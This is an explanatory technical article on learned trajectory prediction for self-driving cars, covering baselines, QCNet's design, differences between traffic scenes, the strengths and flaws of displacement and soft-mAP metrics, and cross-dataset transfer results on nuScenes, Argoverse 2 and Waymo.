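# How reliable learned trajectory forecasts are across kinds of traffic scene

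## How a learned trajectory predictor works and how traffic scenes differ

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where the road users around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because its manoeuvres take time. For example, whether it can safely pull out in front of a van depends on where the van will be three or four seconds from now. Perception software first turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of tracked objects. Software called the trajectory predictor then forecasts the objects' paths, and the planner uses those forecasts to choose the car's own path.

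An agent is any road user in the scene, such as a truck, cyclist or pedestrian. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it predicts, usually 3 to 8 seconds. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) sort prediction methods into three families in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*. Physics-based methods use hand-written rules of motion to project where an agent will go. Planning-based methods assume each agent is pursuing a goal and work out the best route to it. Deep-learning methods fit a neural network to recorded traffic, and they now dominate the public benchmarks. Physics-based methods are far simpler, and researchers still use them as a baseline.

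### Forecasts without learning

The simplest useful rule assumes that everyone keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) defines this constant-velocity baseline by an agent's last two observed positions. The difference between them is the latest step, which the baseline repeats for the length of the forecast. The rule needs no training, no map and no knowledge of anyone else in the scene. Its weakness is that it also repeats any measurement error in the latest step, so an error of 10 centimetres shifts the end of a twelve-step forecast by 1.2 metres.

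A Kalman filter deals with the noise by using more of the past. Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, describe the version that serves as a reference for highway traffic. The filter keeps an estimate of the vehicle's position and velocity, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. For each past observation it does three things:

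1. It moves the estimate forward one time step at constant velocity, and widens the uncertainty to allow for small random accelerations.
2. It compares the resulting position with the measured one.
3. It corrects the estimate by part of the difference. The correction is larger when the estimate is uncertain and the measurement is precise.

After the last observation, the filter repeats only its prediction step until it reaches the horizon. Mercat and colleagues give it 3 seconds of history, with five positions per second, and then predict 25 steps of 0.2 seconds each. The forecast is a nearly straight path with a region of uncertainty that grows along it. They note that constant velocity is a good fit on freeways.

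A constant-velocity forecast ignores acceleration, even when a car is braking. *SANDO* (2026), a paper on planning paths among moving obstacles, gives the reason. An error in the estimated velocity produces a position error that grows in proportion to time, whereas an error in the estimated acceleration produces one that grows with time squared. After 6 seconds, a velocity error of 0.5 metres per second puts the forecast 3 metres out, and an acceleration error of 0.5 metres per second squared puts it 9 metres out. Acceleration is also harder to estimate from noisy positions. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes other variants that hold the turn rate constant instead, which suits a vehicle already in a bend.

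None of these rules can predict a change in motion. A car slowing for a red light and a car about to turn right may have identical tracks up to the last observation. A predictor needs information about the road layout and the other agents to tell them apart, and this is the main argument for learning from data.

### One forecast through a neural network

QCNet, presented in *Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is a good example of a modern design and remains in use. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranks QCNet's encoder among the most effective in academia and industry, though the two papers share a lead author. An independent group chose QCNet as the predictor for a study of 24 datasets, *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026).

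The network receives each agent's position, heading, velocity and type at each recent moment, plus its displacement since the previous moment. It also receives lanes and crosswalks from the map as outlines made of points, with labels such as the kind of road user a lane is for. Earlier predictors drew all of this as an overhead image and processed that image, which introduced rounding errors and required heavy computation.

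Two cars in the same situation should get the same forecast, wherever they are and whichever way they are heading. The usual next step is therefore to shift and rotate the scene until the agent of interest sits at the origin and faces a fixed direction. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) still describes this agent-centred frame as common practice. QCNet instead gives every element its own local frame and describes any pair of elements by four numbers: the distance between them, the direction from one to the other, the difference in their orientations and the gap in time. Moving or rotating the whole scene changes none of these. The design also reduces computation, because the network can reuse most of its earlier calculations when new observations arrive.

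The network then encodes each element as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates these lists by attention, which adds to one element's list a weighted sum of the others. Training determines how the network computes the weights. QCNet updates an agent's list first with the agent's own earlier states, then with lanes and crosswalks within 50 metres, and then with other agents in the same range. It repeats this sequence several times. By the end, the approaching car's list also contains information about the bend in its lane and the pedestrian beside the crosswalk.

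A decoder turns this encoding into forecasts. Since the car might go straight on or turn, the decoder produces several alternative paths, called modes, often six. It starts each mode as a separate set of numbers and updates them using the target's history, the map, the neighbours and the other modes. QCNet first drafts each path in pieces, for example three 2-second pieces for a 6-second forecast, so that it can predict later pieces using the part of the map the car is expected to have reached. A second pass corrects each draft and assigns it a probability. For the car at the junction, the output might be 0.6 for going straight on and 0.3 for a right turn, with the remaining 0.1 spread over slower or rarer versions of both.

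The predictor outputs a mixture of Laplace distributions, which are bell-like curves with a sharp peak. Each mode has a weight and, at each future time step, a most likely position and a spread around it. The forecast is the weighted sum of the modes.

Training adjusts the network's parameters until its forecasts match recorded futures, but each recorded scene has only one outcome. A recording of a car going straight on doesn't show that it might have turned. If training pulled all six modes towards the recorded path, they would end up as six copies of one forecast. QCNet therefore uses a winner-take-all rule, which corrects only the mode that came closest to the recorded path, while a separate term in the training objective adjusts the probabilities. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou and colleagues point out that this rule often leaves near-duplicate modes whose probabilities are hard to tell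 apart.

The probabilities come from how often each kind of outcome followed similar situations in the training recordings. If most drivers at similar junctions went straight, the predictor assigns a higher probability to going straight. This is sensible as long as the people around the car behave like those in the recordings.

Many predictors forecast each agent separately, which causes problems when several agents interact. Six modes for each of five agents can combine in 7,776 ways, and some of those combinations will put two cars in the same place. Newer designs, including one in *Mode-as-Sequence*, instead output a few joint futures for the whole scene.

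### What changes from one scene to another

A scene type is a kind of traffic setting, such as a highway, a signalled intersection, a roundabout or a crowd of pedestrians. The most obvious difference between them is scale. In 6 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 180 metres and a pedestrian about 8 metres, so a 2-metre error is trivial for the car but large for the pedestrian. Speed also affects how much of the scene matters. QCNet's 50-metre neighbourhood covers a good part of a city junction, but a car on a highway passes through it in less than two seconds. Wang and colleagues note that highway drivers may need to look much further ahead than drivers on local streets.

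Curvature matters at least as much. When a car circles a roundabout at 6 metres per second on a radius of 15 metres, a constant-velocity forecast follows the tangent and is about 10 metres from the car after 3 seconds. On a highway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, the same kind of forecast for a car travelling at 30 metres per second is off by only about 4 metres after 3 seconds. That is still more than a lane's width, so even highway predictors benefit from knowing the lane lines.

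A map helps a predictor more where vehicles keep to marked lanes, because the lane ahead rules out most other paths. It rules out very little where scooters filter between cars or people walk across an open square. Density also matters, because in a crowd nearly everyone's path depends on someone else's. So does the mix of agents, because a bus, a bicycle and a child differ in how they can move within a second.

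Finally, traffic scenes differ in customs and laws. Wang and colleagues list the side of the road people drive on as one influence on motion. This can vary even within a dataset, as in nuScenes, which combines recordings from the United States with some from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It is harder to tell from a map who yields at an unmarked crossing or how small a gap a driver will accept when merging.

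Researchers study these differences using public datasets, each covering a few scene types in a few places. The table gives the main examples, with the countries, agents, viewpoints, map information and sizes that Westny and colleagues list.

| Scene type | Dataset | Country | Agents | Recorded from | Map | Size (samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | highD | Germany | Vehicles | Drone | Lane lines | 129,786 |
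| Highway, interactive | exiD | Germany | Vehicles | Drone | Yes | 311,309 |
| Intersections, roundabouts, merges | INTERACTION | USA, China, Germany, Bulgaria | Mixed | Drone | Yes | 62,022 |
| Intersections | inD | Germany | Mixed | Drone | Yes | 155,609 |
| Roundabouts | rounD | Germany | Mixed | Drone | Yes | 111,973 |
| Roundabouts | openDD | Germany | Mixed | Drone | Yes | 370,073 |
| City driving | nuScenes | USA, Singapore | Mixed | Car | Yes | 195,103 |
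| City driving | Argoverse 2 | USA | Mixed | Car | Yes | 249,880 |
| City driving | Waymo Open Motion | USA | Mixed | Car | Yes | 576,012 |
| Pedestrians | ETH/UCY | Switzerland, Cyprus | Pedestrians | Fixed camera | No | about 4,000 in each of 5 subsets |

The dataset sizes in the table are only a rough guide, since they depend on how researchers cut the recordings into samples. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) trained on 32,000 vehicle trajectories from nuScenes and 1.8 million from Waymo. That gap is much wider than the table suggests.

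The datasets are also geographically uneven. Five of the six drone datasets in the table come entirely from Germany, so comparing rounD with nuScenes, for example, changes the country and the viewpoint as well as the road layout. Viewpoint matters because a drone can record the whole junction from above, whereas a truck can hide other road users from a car's sensors. No viewpoint gives perfect tracks. The NGSIM freeway recordings that Mercat and colleagues used contain perception errors, so even a perfect forecast would appear slightly wrong when compared with them.

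The prediction task also differs between datasets. According to Feng and colleagues, a model receives 1 second of past motion and predicts the next 8 seconds in Waymo, receives 5 and predicts 6 in Argoverse 2, and receives 2 and predicts 6 in nuScenes. Map points are about 1 metre apart in nuScenes and half a metre apart in Waymo. The usual ETH/UCY set-up has 3.2 seconds of past motion and 4.8 seconds of future motion.

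The city-driving datasets Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 contain rather different traffic. Feng and colleagues sorted their trajectories by shape and found that straight ones make up between 54% and 68%, and that the share of left and right turns is about twice as high in Waymo as in the other two. They also measured difficulty by how far a Kalman filter's forecast ends from the true position. The easiest band, with a gap of less than 10 metres, contains about 42% of nuScenes samples and 46% of Argoverse 2 samples, but only about 24% of Waymo samples. Much of the traffic in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 is therefore fairly easy to extrapolate, which leaves a smaller share of harder examples for training a network.

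### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the situations in which a model is used differ from those in its training data, either in kind or in how often each occurs. Wang and colleagues separate three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a model trained on city streets receives tracks at highway speed. In label shift, the outcomes change, as when more of the cars turn. In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, drivers approaching a crosswalk where someone is waiting may usually stop in one city but not in another, even though the input tracks and map are the same. Concept shift is arguably the most troublesome of the three because the input need not look unusual. Moving a model to a new city can easily cause all three at once.

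A network can fit its training scenes closely and still forecast badly in a different kind of scene. Training sets the network's parameters, 7.66 million of them in one version of QCNet, so that the average error over the recorded scenes is small. Many different settings would do this about equally well, but their forecasts can differ sharply for a scene unlike any in the recordings, and nothing in the training procedure favours the setting that would be right there. Developers test the network on scenes held back from training, which shows whether it has merely memorised its examples. But scenes held back from the same collection usually share its cities, speeds, customs and sensors, so a good score on them is evidence only about scenes from that source.

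A network can unintentionally learn patterns specific to its training scenes. In the ETH/UCY recordings, most people in the scene called Hotel walk up or down the picture, while most people in the other four scenes walk across it. Schöller and colleagues argue that a network trained on those four learns to expect sideways movement from pedestrians in general, even though its inputs include no map. If the inputs are absolute coordinates, the network can also associate particular spots with particular movements. To counter these effects, they gave the network relative motion instead of positions and rotated the training paths at random.

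QCNet's local frames remove the dependence on place and compass direction by design. The network can still learn typical speeds, lane widths, the spacing between cars and drivers' willingness to yield from its training data, and these also differ between scene types. The constant-velocity baseline has no fitted parameters, so it cannot learn any of these. Its errors come only from agents changing speed or direction and from noisy measurements. Mercat and colleagues' Kalman filter uses the same rule of motion, but they fitted its noise settings to freeway recordings, so its uncertainty estimates may be wrong on other kinds of road.

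## What ADE and FDE measure and what they miss

Nearly every published score for a trajectory predictor rests on one measurement: the straight-line distance between an agent's forecast position and its true position at the same moment. Call this distance e(t), where t counts the forecast's time steps from 1 to T. *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (2026) uses the two standard summaries in their plainest form, for predictors that are scored on a single forecast:

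- Average displacement error: ADE = [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(T)] / T
- Final displacement error: FDE = e(T)

A benchmark averages these over its test cases, and lower is better.

Two invented cases illustrate ADE and FDE. In the first, a car is travelling at 30 m/s and the forecast keeps it at that speed, but the driver brakes at 2 m/s². Braking at a constant rate a shortens the distance covered in t seconds by ½at², which here is t² metres. The forecast is 1 metre too far ahead after 1 second, 4 metres after 2 seconds and 9 metres after 3. With one position per second, ADE is the mean of these errors, 4.67 metres, and FDE is the last one, 9 metres.

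In the second case, the forecast has a pedestrian stopping at the kerb, but she walks on into the road at 1.4 m/s. The errors are 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 metres, so ADE is 2.8 metres and FDE is 4.2 metres.

The pedestrian forecast may be the more dangerous of the two, even though the car's FDE is more than twice as large. The braking car is still in its lane and doing 24 m/s, and a driver following at a normal distance has time to slow down. The pedestrian's 4.2-metre error is the difference between standing on the kerb and having crossed the nearest lane. Neither ADE nor FDE accounts for what the agent might hit. They also ignore the direction of the error, so a forecast 2 metres too far along the lane scores the same as one 2 metres over the centre line.

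ADE also depends on how often the benchmark samples positions. For the braking car, ADE is 4.67 metres with one position per second, 3.79 with two and 3.15 with ten, because denser sampling includes more of the early forecast, where errors are small. FDE is 9 metres at all three rates.

### Scoring several modes

When a predictor outputs K modes, most benchmarks score only the best one. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on rare and difficult driving cases, gives the first three of these formulas, and Feng and colleagues give the fourth. ADE(k) and FDE(k) are the ADE and FDE of mode k.

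- minADE_K = the minimum of ADE(k) over k = 1, …, K
- minFDE_K = the minimum of FDE(k) over k = 1, …, K
- Miss rate = the share of test cases in which minFDE_K is more than 2 metres
- brier-minFDE_K = minFDE_K + (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the best mode

Suppose the predictor gives the pedestrian a second mode, "walks on", with a probability of 0.1. That mode is exactly right, so minFDE falls from 4.2 metres to 0 and the case no longer counts as a miss. Only brier-minFDE reflects the low probability given to this outcome, because it adds a penalty of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 to the minFDE of 0. But this penalty can never exceed 1, regardless of the agent's speed or the consequences.

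With more than two modes, the penalty also rewards overconfidence. For example, a predictor might have an accurate mode for each movement at a junction where 60% of drivers go straight on, 30% turn right and 10% turn left. If it assigns the true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its average penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.324. If it assigns two thirds, one third and zero, the average falls to 0.300, so it scores better by ruling out the left turn altogether. This happens because the formula uses only the probability of the mode that came true. The full Brier score, after which the penalty is named, also penalises the probability placed on each of the other modes, and its average is lowest when the predictor assigns the true probabilities.

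### Which benchmark uses which metric

Feng and colleagues note that researchers have never agreed on a common set of metrics, so each dataset has its own.

| Benchmark | Horizon | Modes scored (K) | Usual metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 6, also 1 | brier-minFDE (main metric), minADE, minFDE, miss rate |
| Waymo Open Motion | 8 s | 6 | soft mAP (main metric), miss rate, minADE, minFDE |
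| nuScenes | 6 s | 5 and 10, also 1 | minADE, minFDE, miss rate |
| ETH/UCY | 4.8 s | 20 | minADE, minFDE |

Soft mAP, short for soft mean average precision, comes from object detection and works differently from the rest. According to Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the official description of the benchmark, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Sort the agents into eight groups by the shape of their true path, such as straight, left turn, right U-turn or stationary.
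2. Within each group, rank all the forecasts by the predictor's confidence in them.
3. Count a forecast as correct if it lands inside a rectangle around the true position. Only the most confident hit for each agent counts, and any further hits are ignored.
4. Move down the ranking and track two quantities: the share of forecasts so far that are correct, and the share of agents that have received a hit. Plot one against the other and take the area under the curve.
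5. Average the areas over the eight groups, then over three moments (3, 5 and 8 seconds) and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

Step 5 gives a rare U-turn group the same weight as the straight driving that dominates the data. The displacement metrics do this only if researchers report them separately for each group.

### Scoring all agents together

The metrics so far are computed separately for each agent, so a predictor can score well even when it combines paths that could not happen together. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, and car A goes first while car B waits. A predictor gives two futures for the scene, "both go" and "both wait". Each car's path is exactly right in one of them, so minFDE is 0 for both cars. But neither future is right for the whole scene, because each puts one car's endpoint 10 metres from its true position.

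Joint metrics catch this by choosing the best future once for the whole scene. For M agents:

- Joint minFDE_K = the minimum, over k = 1, …, K, of [FDE₁(k) + … + FDE_M(k)] / M

In the example, each future is correct for one car and 10 metres off for the other, so the joint error is 5 metres. For any given set of joint futures, the joint error is at least as high as the error from choosing separately for each agent. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same distinction for errors averaged over time.

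Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* applies the formula to pairs of interacting agents, with up to six joint futures over 8 seconds. A joint future counts as a hit only if both agents land inside their rectangles. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* explains that in Argoverse 2's multi-agent version, each joint future is a "world" with one path for every scored agent, and the benchmark averages the errors within a world. Forecast pedestrians can walk through one another even when the joint error is low, so some benchmarks count overlapping paths separately.

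### Speed and horizon

If the two example forecasts made the same mistakes but ran for 6 seconds instead of 3, the car's FDE would rise from 9 metres to 36 and the pedestrian's from 4.2 to 8.4. The effect is large in practice too. Xu, Cheng and Sester (2026), in *MoCAR*, measured a minFDE₆ of 1.25 metres for QCNet on Argoverse 2's validation scenes at the usual 6 seconds. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, measured 0.70 metres after training QCNet on the same dataset with a 4.1-second horizon and less map information.

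Two scores from the same dataset may not be comparable. For Trajectron++, an older predictor, *SAIL* lists an FDE on nuScenes of 9.52 metres for the most likely forecast, while *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* reports 1.86 metres. The first figure is for forecasts 6 seconds ahead. The second is for six time steps, which is 3 seconds at nuScenes's labelling rate, and covers only vehicles with a long enough recorded history.

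Dividing each error by the distance travelled would reverse the order of the two examples. The braking car covers 81 metres in 3 seconds, so its 9-metre error is 11%, while the pedestrian's is 100%. This order seems to match the danger better, but the ratio is undefined for an agent that stays still, because the distance is zero.

Waymo adjusts for speed in another way, by shrinking the rectangle for slow agents. Below 1.4 m/s, a brisk walking pace, the rectangle is half its full width and length. It grows steadily with the agent's speed and reaches full size at 11 m/s, so a car on a highway at 30 m/s gets the same rectangle as one in city traffic at 11 m/s.

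### Credit for the best guess

Best-of-K scoring counts only the closest of K forecasts and ignores the errors in the rest. The predictor in *SAIL* has an FDE on nuScenes of 6.45 metres for its most likely forecast, 2.42 for the best of five and 1.99 for the best of ten. Wang, Pan and Liu (2026), in *IMR*, report a similar drop on Argoverse 2, from 3.54 metres for the most likely forecast to 1.08 for the best of six. Their most likely forecast ends more than 2 metres from the true position in 51% of cases, compared with 12% for the best of six. A planner cannot identify in advance which of the six is closest.

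Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* that best-of-K is unfair by itself, because evenly spread, uninformed "shotgun" guesses can score well by luck. They score only the most likely forecast, which they consider more useful to a planner. But if 60% of drivers at a junction go straight on and 40% turn, a predictor that knows these odds will still be wrong 40% of the time with this metric, and score no better than one that never considered the turn. Reporting both K = 1 and K = 6, as Argoverse 2 papers usually do, at least shows how much of a score depends on the extra guesses.

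How widely a predictor should spread its guesses depends on the metric. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, point out that miss rate and soft mAP reward spread, since a second guess inside the same window doesn't improve the score. With minFDE, putting several guesses close together on the most likely path can score better. Suppose a future has a 1% chance of happening and lies 30 metres from all the other guesses. Covering it lowers the average error by 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 metres. If the same guess could instead take half a metre off the error in the other 99% of cases, perhaps by covering a slightly slower version of the main path, it would lower the average by 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5 metres. The predictor would then get a better minFDE by leaving the rare future without a forecast.

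Knoche and colleagues also measured how much the choice of forecasts matters. They trained a predictor, DONUT-NLL, to output a probability distribution over future positions, and wrote a separate procedure for each type of metric to pick six forecasts from it. On Waymo's test set, with the same trained network, the forecasts picked for minFDE had a minFDE of 1.03 metres and a soft mAP of only 0.165. Those picked for soft mAP had a minFDE of 1.33 metres and a soft mAP of 0.502. Part of the gap between two predictors on a leaderboard may therefore come from how each one selects its forecasts rather than how well it has learned traffic.

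The same experiment exposed a problem with QCNet's stated uncertainty that minFDE had not revealed. If a predictor's stated uncertainty is accurate, choosing the six guesses that are best according to that uncertainty should improve minFDE, or at least not worsen it. For QCNet, it made minFDE much worse. Knoche and colleagues attribute this to QCNet aligning its uncertainty with the agent's last observed heading, which is the wrong direction once the path bends. A planner that leaves a margin around each forecast relies on that uncertainty, but minFDE uses only the predicted positions.

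### Averages and the worst cases

Straight driving makes up most of the data, so it dominates the average. Xu and colleagues separated out the 3,007 validation cases in Argoverse 2 in which the agent turns by at least 45 degrees, roughly one case in eight. Their predictor's minFDE₆ was 1.99 metres on these cases and 1.07 metres on the rest. The overall figure of 1.17 metres is close to the error on the rest, so it doesn't show how much larger the error is on turns.

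Errors in the worst cases are several times the average. *SAIL* ranked each predictor's nuScenes cases by that predictor's errors and averaged the worst 1%. For the paper's own predictor, the best of five forecasts ended 17.21 metres from the true position in these cases, against 2.42 metres overall. Thuremella and colleagues did the same for MTR, a large predictor, in city driving. Its most likely forecast ended 35.30 metres from the true position in the worst 1% of cases, against 6.59 metres overall.

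A ratio of five to seven between the average of the worst 1% of errors and the overall mean isn't alarming in itself. If errors followed an exponential distribution, a common shape for quantities with many small values and a few large ones, the ratio would be 5.6. The concern is the size of the errors in metres, because a planner has to deal with individual forecasts. Predictors can also rank differently on their hardest cases than they do overall. In *SAIL*'s comparison, MTR had a slightly lower overall minADE₅ than the paper's own predictor (1.15 metres against 1.18) but was a metre worse on its hardest 1% (7.84 against 6.84).

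### Leading scores in 2026

Waymo has no formal competition this year, but its leaderboards still accept entries (Waymo, *Challenges*). The results in the table are the best or nearly the best in recent papers, except on nuScenes, where others have published lower errors.

| Benchmark | Predictor | Scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, several models combined | IMR | brier-minFDE₆ 1.63, minFDE₆ 1.08 m, miss rate 12% | Wang, Pan and Liu |
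| Argoverse 2, single model | DONUT | brier-minFDE₆ 1.79, minFDE₆ 1.16 m, miss rate 14% | Xu and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2, joint | IMR | joint brier-minFDE₆ 1.59, joint minFDE₆ 1.08 m | Wang, Pan and Liu |
| Waymo, picks for soft mAP | DONUT-NLL | soft mAP 0.502, miss rate 9%, minFDE₆ 1.33 m | Knoche and colleagues |
| Waymo, picks for minFDE | DONUT-NLL | soft mAP 0.165, miss rate 12%, minFDE₆ 1.03 m | Knoche and colleagues |
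| nuScenes | SAIL | minADE₅ 1.18 m, minFDE₅ 2.42 m, miss rate 50% | *SAIL* |
| ETH/UCY | SAIL | minADE 0.17 m, minFDE 0.27 m | *SAIL* |

On Argoverse 2, combining models helps noticeably. Wang, Pan and Liu trained ten copies of their network from different random starting points and merged their 60 predicted futures into six. Among single models, brier-minFDE₆ has fallen from QCNet's 1.91 in 2023 to 1.79. The invented pedestrian, whom the predictor gave a 90% chance of staying on the kerb, would score 0.81, a good result by this standard.

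Joint prediction is harder than predicting one agent, yet IMR's joint score is slightly lower (better) than its single-agent score, probably because the joint version scores more agents in each scene, including easier ones. The ranking also depends on the metric. QCNeXt, an older predictor, has a lower joint minFDE₆ (1.02 metres) than IMR, but IMR leads because it assigns better probabilities.

The nuScenes ranking is less settled. Wizwand's *Motion Forecasting on nuScenes (test)*, which collects published results, lists the predictors SHARP, with a minADE₅ of 1.13 metres and a miss rate of 28%, and Goal-LBP, with a minADE₅ of 1.02 metres. The page is a secondary source, but these entries are reason enough not to treat SAIL as the leader.

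Scores on ETH/UCY have hardly moved in five years. *Socialality Anchors* (2026) reports a minADE of 0.18 metres and a minFDE of 0.27 for the 2021 predictor Y-net, and 0.17 and 0.29 for its own new predictor. These scores are averages over five scenes, and the new predictor's minFDE is 0.16 metres in the Hotel scene but 0.43 in the University scene. All of these scores also use the best of 20 forecasts for each pedestrian. *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports an ADE of 0.29 metres and an FDE of 0.51 with a single forecast per pedestrian.

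### Why researchers keep displacement errors

ADE and FDE have lasted despite their many faults, in good part because they are simple. Anyone with the forecasts and the recorded paths can compute ADE in a few lines of code, and two groups that do so will get the same number. By contrast, a test in which the forecasts control a simulated car requires a planner and a model of how the other drivers respond, and the result depends on both.

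Within one benchmark, displacement errors also allow fair comparisons. Every predictor gets the same scenes, horizon and number of modes, so the difference between QCNet's 1.29 metres and DONUT's 1.16 on the Argoverse 2 test set comes from the predictors. Waymo and Argoverse 2 keep the true futures of their test scenes on their own servers, so entrants can't train on them. Waymo also accepts only three submissions every 30 days, which limits how far entrants can tune a predictor to the test set by trial and error.

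Most of the faults lie in how researchers summarise the distances, and more detailed reporting can largely fix them. Feng and colleagues, for example, report scores separately for each path shape and each band of Kalman-filter error. Knoche and colleagues, despite their criticism, propose keeping the existing benchmarks and changing how predictors are trained. More detailed reporting would reveal many of the failures described above, but it would not solve everything, because a predictor with a lower ADE does not always make a car drive better.

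### Why withheld tests are still in-domain

Scenes held back for testing usually resemble the training scenes. Yao and colleagues list what the two sets of scenes have in common:

- The same type of sensors recorded them, and the same software cleaned up the tracks. If that software smooths away small swerves, it does so in both sets.
- Their maps have the same format. Waymo's maps, for instance, leave out lane boundaries inside junctions, and a predictor trained on them has learned to do without.
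- They come from the same places. All of Argoverse 2 comes from six US cities.
- The same people chose them by the same rules.

Argoverse 2 and Waymo both consist of scenes selected from recordings for difficult moments and for agents doing something interesting. Their scores therefore don't estimate the average error on an ordinary drive, even in the same cities with the same sensors. An ordinary drive probably contains more easy cases, and it may also contain rare ones that the selection rules missed.

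For these reasons, Yao and colleagues class all such leaderboard scores as in-domain results, meaning that the test data comes from the same source as the training data.

ETH/UCY comes closest to an exception. Researchers train on four of its scenes and test on the fifth, so the test location is new to the predictor. But the kind of agent, the viewpoint and the horizon stay the same.

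## Tests across city-driving datasets and cities

To see how a predictor handles scenes from a new source, researchers train it on one dataset and test it on another without further training, which they call zero-shot transfer. Few groups did this before 2024 because datasets differed in file format, history length, horizon and metrics. Feng and colleagues then released UniTraj, open-source software that converts several datasets to one format and scores every predictor in the same way. Later papers have reused it, including *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026), one of several newer attempts to improve transfer. Westny and colleagues have extended cross-dataset testing well beyond city driving.

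### Three predictors on three datasets

Feng and colleagues trained three predictors separately on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo, and tested each of the nine trained models on all three datasets. The predictors were MTR, with 60.1 million parameters, Wayformer, with 16.5 million, and AutoBot, with 1.5 million. Each received 2 seconds of history and the map within 100 metres, and predicted six possible trajectories for each vehicle over the next 6 seconds. To make the inputs alike, Feng and colleagues spaced all map points half a metre apart and left out details that only some datasets have, such as vehicle size. The table gives MTR's brier-minFDE₆.

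| MTR trained on | Training trajectories | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

Among the predictors trained on a single dataset, the one trained on the test dataset always has the lowest error. Wayformer and AutoBot show the same pattern. The worst case is MTR trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo. Even its best forecast ended 6.72 metres from the true position on average, and it missed by more than 2 metres in 71% of cases, compared with 22% for MTR trained on Waymo.

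AutoBot, the smallest predictor, had the highest error of the three when tested on the same dataset it was trained on, but the lowest in four of the six transfers, including all four to Argoverse 2 or Waymo. For example, after training on Waymo, it had an error of 3.23 on Argoverse 2, compared with 3.63 for MTR. A larger network can fit its training scenes more closely, and may learn patterns specific to those scenes.

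### Two ways to state a transfer loss

How much accuracy MTR lost when it moved from nuScenes to Argoverse 2 depends on the comparison used. E(A, B) denotes the error on dataset B of a predictor trained on dataset A.

- Drop from home = E(A, B) / E(A, A) − 1. This compares one predictor on two test sets.
- Gap to a local predictor = E(A, B) / E(B, B) − 1. This compares two predictors on one test set.

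MTR has an error of 4.50 when it trains on nuScenes and is tested on Argoverse 2. This is 57% higher than its error of 2.86 on nuScenes (the drop from home) and 116% higher than the 2.08 it gets on Argoverse 2 when it trains on local data (the gap to a local predictor). The drop from home is smaller because Argoverse 2 is an easier test, which hides part of the loss. Feng and colleagues publish the errors rather than these percentages, but dividing the errors gives the percentages for all six transfers.

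| MTR trained on → tested on | Drop from home | Gap to a local predictor |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Argoverse 2 | +57% | +116% |
| nuScenes → Waymo | +158% | +246% |
| Argoverse 2 → nuScenes | +79% | +30% |
| Argoverse 2 → Waymo | +125% | +120% |
| Waymo → nuScenes | +46% | +8% |
| Waymo → Argoverse 2 | +70% | +75% |

A developer can use the drop from home to judge how far off a published score will be in a new place. But the drop reflects both unfamiliar scenes and the difficulty of the new test set, so it is a poor measure of what the predictor failed to learn. The gap to a local predictor controls for that difficulty, because both predictors are tested on the same scenes.

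However, that gap depends on how good the local predictor is. On nuScenes, MTR trained on Waymo comes within 8% of the local predictor, but the local predictor was trained on only 32,000 trajectories. The Waymo-trained version is 37% worse than MTR trained on all three datasets, which scores 2.27 on nuScenes.

### Equal amounts of data

Waymo's training set is 56 times the size of nuScenes's, so predictors trained on Waymo might transfer better simply because they were trained on more data. To check this, Feng and colleagues drew 30,000 random samples from each dataset and retrained AutoBot.

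| AutoBot trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 30,000 | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 | 4.91 |
| Argoverse 2, 30,000 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 | 4.21 |
| Waymo, 30,000 | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 | 3.89 |
| All three | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 | 3.06 |

Comparing the averages is slightly unfair because each includes a test on the dataset the predictor was trained on, but the order is the same when two predictors are tested on a third dataset that neither was trained on. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained predictor scores 4.04 and the nuScenes-trained one 4.48, where lower is better. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the variety of Waymo's data, particularly its larger share of turns and of paths that a Kalman filter extrapolates badly.

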